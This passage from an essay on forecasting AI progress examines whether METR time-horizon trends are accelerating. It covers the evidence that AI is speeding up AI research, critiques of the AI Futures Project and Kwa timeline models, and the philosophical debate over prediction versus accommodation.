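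The acceleration appears to have started before the release of the reasoning AIs that are supposed to explain it. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, and Korenblit's broken line also has its break then, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning AI, o1-preview, until September 2024. With so few AIs in the data, the date of the break is uncertain by months, so the timing weakens the explanation but does not refute it.

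A reader of the essay pointed out that the 80% horizons appeared to stagnate after GPT-4, rise fast until o3, and then return to their earlier slope. The author replied that the 50% horizons showed no such slowdown. They still show none if the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update is right. The essay's explanation could still be correct, because it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, but it becomes less likely with each quarter that the pace holds.

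### Must the horizon become infinite?

Another argument is that time horizons must grow superexponentially at some point before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, if it ever does. AGI could do any intellectual task a person can, so it would succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length. Its time horizon would therefore be infinite, whereas an exponential curve is finite at every date.

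Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, wrote in a note for METR that this is a good argument, but he objects to how forecasters use it. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first AI that could automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa sees little data on what the parameter should be.

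Two fitted curves can be hard to tell apart even when their forecasts differ greatly. Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes 4 months. If each doubling takes 4% less time than the one before, the sixth takes 3.3 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 8 years and 4 months. If each takes 8% less, the sixth takes 2.6 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 4 years and 2 months. After six doublings, a 64-fold increase, the forecaster has to distinguish 3.3 months from 2.6 using measurements that are often wrong by a factor of two.

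Even if growth must become superexponential, it need not follow the curve with shrinking doublings, because titotal's quadratic is also superexponential, fits about as well and never becomes infinite. The argument also doesn't imply that the upward bend has begun. It would be just as sound if the horizon doubled at a steady rate until it reached a century and then jumped.

The premise about AGI is also open to question. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who complete it, and many people fail at long projects. Suppose skilled people complete only 40% of the projects that take five years. An AI exactly as capable as those people would have a 50% horizon of less than five years. And if each hour of work carries some chance of a fatal error that no developer can remove entirely, the horizon stays finite however good the AI becomes. An infinite horizon therefore requires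 an AI whose success rate stops falling as tasks get longer, which takes more than human-level ability.

That would flatten Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve for the longest tasks. There is no sign of this yet, but their tasks end at about 30 hours. Beyond that, the measure becomes unclear because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people who work on something for months usually collaborate. Kwa doubts that there is a right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

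### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining story is a loop. Better AIs help researchers to get more done, the researchers find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms produce better AIs. Whether the loop bends the curve upwards depends on how much harder the next discovery is than the last. A simple way to write this down is

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,\sqrt{L\,E}\;A^{-\phi},$$

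where $L$ is research labour, $E$ is the compute available for experiments, and $\phi$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI assistance multiplies labour by $A^{\theta}$, while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The growth rate then changes in proportion to $A^{\theta/2-\phi}$. If $\theta$ is greater than $2\phi$, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and $A$ goes to infinity at a finite date. If it is smaller, progress slows down despite all the help. The same causal chain can therefore produce a singularity or a fading trend, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

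The best evidence that the loop has started comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AIs from all developers gave 1.4.

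METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute to the acceleration in AI progress, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old value.

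Outsiders cannot check that attribution. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is mostly a benchmark trend, which by itself is no better evidence of a cause than the trend in time horizons.

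It is also hard to tell a bend in a trend, where the pace changes, from a step, where progress jumps once and then continues at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public AIs could see a step at Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased AIs in METR's data rule that reading out. A step would fit a one-time gain and a bend would fit the feedback loop, so the choice between these explanations depends heavily on a few data points from inside one company.

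Direct measurements of how much faster researchers work would be a better test, because they concern an earlier link in the chain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the speed-up would have to be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The steps are as follows:

1. Overall progress has doubled in speed while compute has kept its old pace, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. If the two contributed equally before, the factor is three. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
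2. Research needs labour and experiments in roughly equal measure, which is the square root in the formula above. Without extra compute for experiments, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees well with the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this agreement deserves little weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra also derived the tenfold figure from the acceleration it is supposed to explain, rather than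 measuring it.

Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much of it per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies a researcher speed-up of more than two, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, though others at METR disagree. If we run Cotra's steps in reverse, a speed-up of two would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, far short of 1.9. Kwa's figure is a lower bound that covers only coding agents, so it neither contradicts nor confirms METR's estimate.

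Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

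These statements can both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, AI assistance may be keeping progress from slowing, which would make it important even without a bend in the curve. Figures on how much code AI writes therefore cannot establish that the trend is accelerating. The two companies may also actually differ. A formal finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but Google, like Anthropic, is assessing itself. METR has published no comparable study of Google to show whether the same method gives the same answer there.

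### When does plausibility count as evidence?

An explanation gains no support from reproducing the trend it was invented to account for. If the trend had bent the other way, someone would have offered a different explanation that sounded just as sensible. AI forecasters know of both accelerating and limiting factors, so they can always find a few that push in the required direction.

A causal mechanism adds more when its parameters are measured independently of the trend. Separate measurements of compute growth, or of $\theta$ and $\phi$, would narrow the range of plausible bends before anyone looked at time horizons. By MacKay's Occam factor, a forecaster with a narrower range needs less evidence for a bend. Without such measurements, even a correct mechanism is of limited use. Castro and colleagues understood how Spain's epidemic spread but did not know the rates at which people entered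 and left confinement, so their forecasts ranged from control to exponential growth.

An explanation also gains support when it correctly predicts something besides the trend. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the explanation that reinforcement learning produced a one-time gain. If rival explanations fit the kink in the trend just as well, fitting it leaves the probability at 10%. But suppose the explanation also implies that progress has been much slower on work that computers can't check, which would have only a one-in-five chance if the explanation were false. If the slower progress is confirmed, the odds rise fivefold and the probability goes from 10% to 36%.

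Finally, a useful story implies conditions under which it would fail. "Progress will level off unless there is a breakthrough" is weak in this respect, because anyone can call the next improvement a breakthrough after the fact. It would be a much better hypothesis if its supporters specified beforehand what would count as one. The stories differ a good deal on all these points:

| Story | Measured apart from the trend | Other prediction | What would count against it |
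|---|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs | Compute, but not algorithms | At any one date, AIs with more compute do better | Compute slows and the horizon does not |
| Constant failure rate | Nothing yet | Success halves with each half-life of task length | Too many successes on long tasks, as METR's data suggest |
| Base × reasoning | Nothing yet | AIs without reasoning training have stopped improving | The horizon keeps growing with no new method |
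| One-time gain | Share of compute, known to developers | Larger gains where computers can check answers | The fast pace outlasts the rise in that share |
| Unlimited horizon | Nothing yet | Success stops falling with length on very long tasks | Almost nothing before AGI arrives |
| AI speeds up research | Code and staff surveys, both weak | Algorithms improve faster with the same compute | Researchers work much faster and algorithms improve no faster |

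How much weight an explanation deserves also depends on the date of the forecast. Growing inputs matter most for the 2030s, when the cost of further scaling becomes hard to avoid, and they justify expecting a slower trend then unless something else speeds up. For the next year or two, the main choice is between the one-time gain and the research loop, which both fit an upward bend but predict different trends after it. METR's assessment supports the loop at Anthropic, enough to make a return to 7-month doublings in 2027 look less likely than it did a year ago. It doesn't estimate how quickly the loop strengthens, so a forecaster who moves from "AI is speeding up research" to a particular superexponential curve is still choosing that rate by judgement.

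## Is a detailed causal model better than a simple one?

Some forecasters have written out the whole causal chain, assigned a number to every link and used a computer to calculate the date. Three such simulation models, with between 8 and 33 parameters, appeared between April 2025 and February 2026.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to date the first superhuman coder. They defined it as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. Their simpler method extends METR's trend:

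1. Start from the 15-minute 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading AI in early 2025, and set the target at Lifland's 10 years of work or Jurkovic's 1.5 months.
2. Take 4.5 months for the first doubling and choose a shape. Lifland gave 45% to constant doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that slow down.
3. Speed up the calendar, because better AIs help with research.
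4. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have AIs before they release them.

The program draws most of these inputs at random from ranges and repeats the calculation many times. The result depends heavily on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years of work takes about 16 doublings. Before any research speed-up, these take 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, but 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

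Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complex method. It starts when AIs match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench and then adds the time to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. These are the central ones, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
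| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method because it breaks the question into parts that people can forecast independently and add up. The table shows another benefit, which is that the breakdown reveals where the forecasts differ. FutureSearch was the most optimistic on task length, where the forecasters could extrapolate from METR's trend. Its later date comes entirely from the other six gaps, most of which had hardly any data.

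### titotal's objections and the replies

titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the time-horizon method, nine in the full version and about 14 once the gaps came in. METR's trend had 11 data points. I.e. there were more knobs than observations.

Lifland and Jurkovic set most of these parameters by judgement, though, and never fitted them to the 11 points, so Akaike's penalty doesn't apply and overfitting isn't quite the right criticism. titotal's other worry, that a complicated model lets its makers smuggle in the answer they want, seems more accurate. A forecaster with a dozen adjustable guesses can reach almost any date while keeping each guess plausible.

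The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* grants that simpler is better, all else equal. But forecasters who leave out an important factor usually adjust for it by intuition afterwards, so Lifland and colleagues would rather include it in the model as a number that others can see. That is a good argument for transparency, though writing the number down doesn't make it more accurate.

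titotal also found that part of the published analysis did no work. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, which put the date when AIs would match the best humans in 2026. The simulation ignored this fit and used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. (titotal first wrote that the write-up left these ranges out, then corrected this, since they were in a table.) Lifland answered that the curve had informed the ranges and that adjusting a fit by judgement is legitimate. But Lifland basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and the group dropped it from its next model.

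The most damaging objection came from running the model backwards. Its formula for how much AI multiplies the speed of research was

$$m = m_0\left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{x},$$

where $m_0$ is the multiplier at the start, about 1.1, $m_f$ is the multiplier once a superhuman coder exists, 8.5 in Lifland's estimate, and $x$ is the fraction of the way there. For dates before the start, $x$ is negative and $m$ soon drops below 1, as if AI had once made researchers slower. titotal calculated that the model had AI progress running 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution to algorithmic progress over that period was 3–30%.

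This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over no AI help at all:

$$m = 1 + (m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_f-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{x}.$$

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended formula gives a multiplier of 1.87, but the published code gave 3.06. Correcting this error delays the median by nine months. The correction and fixes for other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

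The corrected model with shrinking doublings also matches METR's past data much better. AI Futures Project attributed this largely to luck, since nobody had checked the match before publication. The group later found a separate bug in the curve it had been showing the public, a curve the simulation hadn't produced.

Lifland had the better argument on one point. titotal had objected that the model's date for reaching an infinite horizon stays the same even if AIs start with a horizon of a nanosecond. Lifland replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AIs already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings before 15 minutes. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling at 15 minutes still takes 4.5 months, the first takes around 16 years. The absurd result came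 from changing the starting horizon without changing the first doubling time. Mistakes like this are common in models with many parameters, and often only the people who built the model know which parameters should change together.

### Three stages and 33 parameters

The AI Futures Project published a replacement in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages:

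1. AIs automate coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AIs acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI research no longer needs people.
3. AIs improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

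All three use the same equations. The model extends METR's trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need and calculates how much effective compute that requires. This estimate determines the share of coding tasks AIs can do at each level of effective compute. Human and AI coders then run experiments, limited by the available computing power. Research taste multiplies the value of the experiments, and the discoveries raise effective compute again.

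In *A simpler AI timelines model*, which METR published in February 2026, Kwa counts 33 parameters in the detailed model. Its developers acknowledge that data support only some of the values and the rest are intuitive guesses. They still prefer the detail because simply extrapolating METR's trend leaves out slower growth in compute, the automation of research, and the possibility that longer tasks get relatively easier. A forecaster has to weigh these factors somehow, and a model lets other people see how they were weighed and put in their own numbers.

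A detailed model also lets the developers explain why they changed their minds. With central parameter values, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gives December 2031. About two of the five years' difference come from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for roughly another year, the need for experiments as well as labour for another, and revised parameters for the last. In the old model, the developers also failed to account for discoveries getting harder to make. They assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast.

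But the developers also report that improving the model changed their forecasts more than new data had. I take that as a warning about the next version too, because if changing the model's structure shifts the forecast by years, a structure nobody has thought of yet could do the same.

New data did matter afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Lifland's median for an Automated Coder forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, a change that no measurement required but that he made after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

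The parts of a larger model also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa reported that changing a setting for the coding stage also lengthened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer ran several variants to find out why. The main reason seemed to be that this period started later, when compute grows more slowly, but the developer then noticed a second way the setting could affect it.

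### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. With $A$ for the efficiency of algorithms, $L$ for human research labour and $C$ for compute, its first equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of research tasks that AIs can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AIs do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people. At 99% it gets a hundred times as many. The exponent $\alpha$ limits how much this extra labour speeds up research. In Kwa's ranges, $\alpha$ is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold gain in labour per task speeds up research only 1.6 to 5 times. The exponent $\zeta$ similarly limits the effect of extra compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly discoveries get harder.

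The second equation turns capability into automation:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CA - \ln E_{1/2})}}.$$

$E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which AIs can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how fast automation rises after that. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes $e^{1/v}$ times as much effective compute. Kwa put $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiplier is between 4.5 and 67.

A hand calculation nearly reproduces the full simulation's answer. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, $f$ is 37.5% in January 2026 and $1/v$ is 2.85. For $f$ to reach 99%, the odds $f/(1-f)$ must rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165, so effective compute must grow by a factor of $165^{2.85}$, about two million. In Kwa's model, algorithms improve fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, two-million-fold growth takes 5.7 years, until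 late 2031. The full simulation, in which automation speeds research up while harder discoveries and scarcer compute slow it down, has a median in 2032.

Kwa left several things out of the model on purpose, mostly so that it would err towards later dates. In the model, AIs never automate the last small part of research, so people always remain a bottleneck, and extra work on easy tasks can't make up for a shortage on hard ones. The model doesn't treat research taste separately, and it has no time horizon, and so no superexponential growth in it. One simplification pushes towards earlier dates, which is that enough compute could in principle make up for any shortage of labour.

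Kwa concludes that the larger model's findings still hold in a simpler model, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The first conclusion deserves some caution because Kwa took the parameter ranges partly from other AI forecasting models and made the path of compute after 2030 imitate the one in the AI Futures Model. Models that share inputs tend to agree even when those inputs are wrong.

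### One parameter and 21 years

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model is that it is sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. In the model, each doubling takes $d$ times as much progress in effective compute as the one before. In METR's note, changing $d$ alone moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Most of this follows from arithmetic. Going from a horizon of one hour to 125 years of work takes 18 doublings. With $d$ equal to 1, those doublings together need 18 times as much progress as the first one. With $d$ at 0.92 they need 9.7 times as much, and at 0.85 only 6.3 times. The extra progress would also have to come in the 2030s, when compute grows more slowly in the model.

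This is uncomfortable because the 2049 date comes from $d = 1$, the plain exponential, which is a perfectly ordinary choice. The date also depends heavily on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to an exponential delayed the Automated Coder by only five years, to 2034.

Lifland chose the central value of $d$, 0.92, by judgement. According to the *Response to titotal's critique*, Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at various task lengths without looking at what the estimates implied for $d$. These estimates suggested that the formula made the difficulty of doublings fall too quickly for short tasks compared with long ones. Lifland found no equally simple formula that worked better, and ruled out values such as 0.7 partly because they fit the past badly. This is a sensible way to make a guess, but the guess can't support a forecast that varies by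 two decades.

Leaving $d$ out, as Kwa does, amounts to assuming with certainty that horizon growth won't be superexponential, which makes the forecasts look more precise without removing the uncertainty. Kwa's real advantage is that $f$ and $v$ are easier to measure. Randomised trials can estimate uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work, and repeating them would show how fast it rises. Kokotajlo agrees that a good uplift study every six months would give a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons do, if the data existed.

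Kwa acknowledges that the simple model has a weakness too, because it probably can't be tested on data from before 2026. It mainly describes the automation of research, and there was hardly any before 2025. In the comments on *A simpler AI timelines model*, one of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted that uplift measurements would narrow the forecasts much, but thought the change in uplift since 2025 might already count against the 2049 scenario. A test against that change would cover only a short period, but both models could fail it.

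### Simple and complex forecasts in other fields

Researchers in other fields have compared simple and complex methods on questions whose answers are known. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers with numerical results, complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones.

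Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use a forecast can easily understand how the forecaster made it, which is not the same as having few parameters. The AI Futures Model does badly on this test. Kwa could not find all of its equations in one place, and felt able to follow it only after about an hour with two of its developers. Still, I wouldn't apply the 27% figure to AI, because researchers can only compare methods where they know the outcomes, and no one has yet fully automated AI research. The review also doesn't show that causal knowledge makes forecasts worse, since a simple method can include it.

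Ecologists have tested whether having the right mechanism improves forecasts. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, used four simulated populations and seven laboratory records of flour beetles. They knew the true equations for the simulated populations because they had generated the data with them. They fitted those equations with a standard method that explores parameter values at random and settles on the plausible ones. The competing method used no population equations. It found past moments that resembled the present and based its forecast on what had happened next.

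The competitor gave the best short-term forecasts. The fitted equations had the right form, but their parameters were often far from the true values.

In *Does model-free forecasting really outperform the true model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) objected that the problem was how the model had been fitted. Standard fitting methods can give biased estimates when a population fluctuates chaotically, and a simple change removed the bias and reversed the result. Perretti and colleagues replied in *The true model myth*.

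I think Hartig and Dormann are right that the experiment doesn't count against mechanisms in general. But it shows that a correct mechanism with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than no mechanism. AI forecasters are in a worse position than the ecologists were, because they don't know the true equations and choose many of the parameters by judgement. They also can't use the ecologists' alternative, which was to find earlier moments like the present one and copy what happened next. A long record of beetle numbers contains such moments because the numbers rise and fall, but AI capability has only gone up.

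### When the detail is worth having

As with any causal explanation, extra detail is worth adding only if people can measure it separately from the trend. Compute can be measured this way, and the share of research that AIs automate could be, with enough uplift studies. The factor $d$ can't be yet, because the values that matter most concern tasks far longer than any METR has timed. A forecaster who still needs a parameter like $d$ should show the forecast date for each of several values, including $d = 1$, before averaging over them.

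A model also needs some causal detail to predict what happens if an input changes. Suppose a chip shortage cut the growth of compute from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year. In the hand calculation above, effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and 99% automation would come about a year and a half later. The delay in Kwa's model would be longer, because researchers would also have less compute for experiments. The exact delay depends on guesses about $\zeta$ and $\beta$, but a line through release dates can't give even a rough estimate.

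## Should a successful prediction count for more than a good fit?

Nobody can check a model against 2030 yet, so forecasters defend both simple and detailed models by pointing to data that the models match. It may matter whether the model predicted the data or was fitted to it. Korenblit's broken line, in which progress speeds up in early 2024, was fitted to data that already contained the speed-up. If a forecaster had published the same line in 2023 and two years of new AIs had then followed it, most readers would trust its forecast for 2030 more, even though the line and the data would be the same.

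Philosophers distinguish between predicting evidence and accommodating it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if it was designed to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without having been designed to.

### The case for and against prediction

The dispute goes back to the 1840s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later explained why prediction might merely seem better. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

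Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers and found that most natural scientists and philosophers preferred evidence that a theory had predicted, but social scientists did not.

The best case for prediction is a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same theory, but almost everyone would rather bet with the second person. That person must have some method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is $1/2^{99}$.

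Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The advantage then nearly vanishes, because anyone can see the pattern. A constant doubling time is a bit like the alternating coin. It is the first curve most analysts would try, so it hardly matters when someone proposed it. A line that breaks in a particular month is more like the irregular sequence, and predicting it in advance would be much more impressive.

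John Worrall, whose view has been among the most influential, argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that how well evidence confirms a theory depends on whether it is use-novel, meaning that nobody needed it to set the theory's free parameters. Whether the theory or the evidence came first makes no difference. Ancient astronomers knew that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, needed adjustable extra circles to reproduce this. In Copernicus's system, it follows from watching the planets from a moving Earth. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's general idea but not Ptolemy's, even though both men already knew about it.

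By this rule, METR's data can support a doubling time of 4.3 months *if* growth is exponential, but the same data cannot also support exponential growth. That seems too strict. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, point out that in Bayesian updating the same data can both set a model's parameters and change the probability of the model. They discuss a climate study that used humidity records from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how strongly humidity responds to human and natural influences. The 95% interval for the human influence excluded zero, so the study used the same records to reject the model without it. An AI forecaster does the same when fitting a quadratic and checking whether the interval for its curvature excludes zero.

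Steele and Werndl explain that Gerhard Schurz would apply Worrall's rule only to models that can fit any data equally well. This seems right for trend models. In a record of 15 AIs, two are enough to fix a straight line. The other 13 could have landed anywhere, so if they stay close to the line, that is evidence for exponential growth. A polynomial with 15 coefficients would have passed through all the points wherever they landed, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it.

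### When does the advantage disappear?

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already in hand, is flawed only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of it and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If we don't know how either of them worked, Penny's success suggests that she didn't overfit, and Annie's good fit is much weaker evidence that she didn't. But if we can see both theories and compare their AIC scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, accept the logic but reply that real scientists never have a complete view of their theories and evidence.

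Roger White argued in 2003 that a successful prediction still counts for somewhat more than a good fit, even to a fully informed scientist. He compares a theorist to an archer. When a curve matches data that the theorist did not use, good aim, meaning a reliable method, is a likely explanation, whereas a curve designed to fit the data would have matched it anyway. Scientists are never quite sure how reliable their own methods are, so successful predictions continue to give them evidence about that reliability.

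A good AIC score can't show whether an AI trend will continue, but results from later AIs test this directly. An analyst who already has those results can set them aside and run much the same test, although it is difficult to choose a curve without being influenced by them.

Dellsén adds, however, that accommodated data are more likely than predicted data to be accurate, because nobody can have faked or adjusted them to fit a hypothesis that did not exist yet. This matters little for most AI forecasters, who have no control over the measurements. METR is an exception because it drew a trend line and then tested it with its own measurements of later AIs, but progress turned out faster than its original line.

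### One curve, two forecasters

Suppose there are ten candidate curves for next year's time horizons, and exactly one is right. The right curve has a 90% chance of fitting the new AIs within measurement error. Each wrong curve has a 20% chance of fitting by luck, independently of the others. Ann announces curve C in January. Bob waits until December, tries all ten curves and picks one at random from those that fit, which also turns out to be C.

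A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Ann knows which curve is right and an 80% chance that she picked one at random. Before the data, her announcement gives C a probability of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 28%. When C fits, Bayes' theorem raises this to

$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.9}{0.28 \times 0.9 + 0.72 \times 0.2} = 64\%.$$

Another reader hears only from Bob. Bob had a 99% chance of finding at least one curve that fits, and on average 2.7 of the ten fit, so for this reader the probability of C is 41%. The table also shows two variations. In one, the reader knows that Ann was guessing. In the other, the reader sees the results for all ten curves, and only C fits.

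| What the reader sees | Ann, who may have insight | Ann, guessing | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that C fits | 64% | 33% | 41% |
| C fits and the other nine miss | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Ann's early announcement doesn't in itself make C more probable. If she was guessing and the reader can see all the curves, C is exactly as probable as when Bob picks it. If she was guessing and the reader sees only that C fits, C is less probable than when Bob finds it by searching, because a random guess is most likely to succeed when many curves fit, which is also when a fit is the weakest evidence. Her advantage in the first column comes entirely from the chance that she knew something, as Keynes and White would both expect.

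The order of events therefore matters most when readers can't judge the curve themselves and must rely on the forecaster. Ann's successful prediction raises the probability that she has insight from 20% to 45%. Bob's fit would barely change the probability that he has insight, since someone with none would also have found a curve that fit. Because Ann and Bob propose the same curve, a reader who hears from both must give it a single probability.

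The 80% in the bottom row depends heavily on the assumption that one of the ten curves is right. If there is an even chance that all ten are wrong, it falls to 29%. Real curves are also not independent, because most of them give nearly the same forecast for the next year. If two of the other curves fit as well as C, C's probability is only 31% instead of 80%, whether Bob chose it or Ann guessed it.

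Analysts could remove most of the difference between Ann and Bob by listing every curve they tried. The philosopher Deborah Mayo shows why this matters with the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and reporting only those would have misled readers.

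### Do model-selection scores already pay for using data twice?

To a large extent, a successful prediction should count for more than a good fit. Steele and Werndl compare two models of six data points, one with a single input and one with two. The larger model fits slightly better, with a mean squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. They then leave out each point in turn, fit both models to the other five and predict the missing one. The larger model's predictions are off by 19.0 on average and the smaller model's by 13.8. The smaller model also scores better on corrected AIC, which is calculated without leaving out any points.

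Cross-validation scores a model's prediction of each point after fitting the model without that point. But the analyst then refits the best-scoring model to all six points, so every point helps both to choose the model and to set its parameters. Corrected AIC uses all the data for both purposes from the start and subtracts a penalty. Steele and Werndl interpret that penalty as a correction for using the data twice, because a score on an equally large set of new data would not need it.

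But the penalty covers only the parameters the analyst counts, not the nine other curves Bob tried and never mentioned. And like cross-validation, it can't replace a test on later AIs.

### What does each test leave out?

A model can predict held-out data very well and still be a poor guide to the future, depending on what the analyst held out. AI trend data allow at least four designs:

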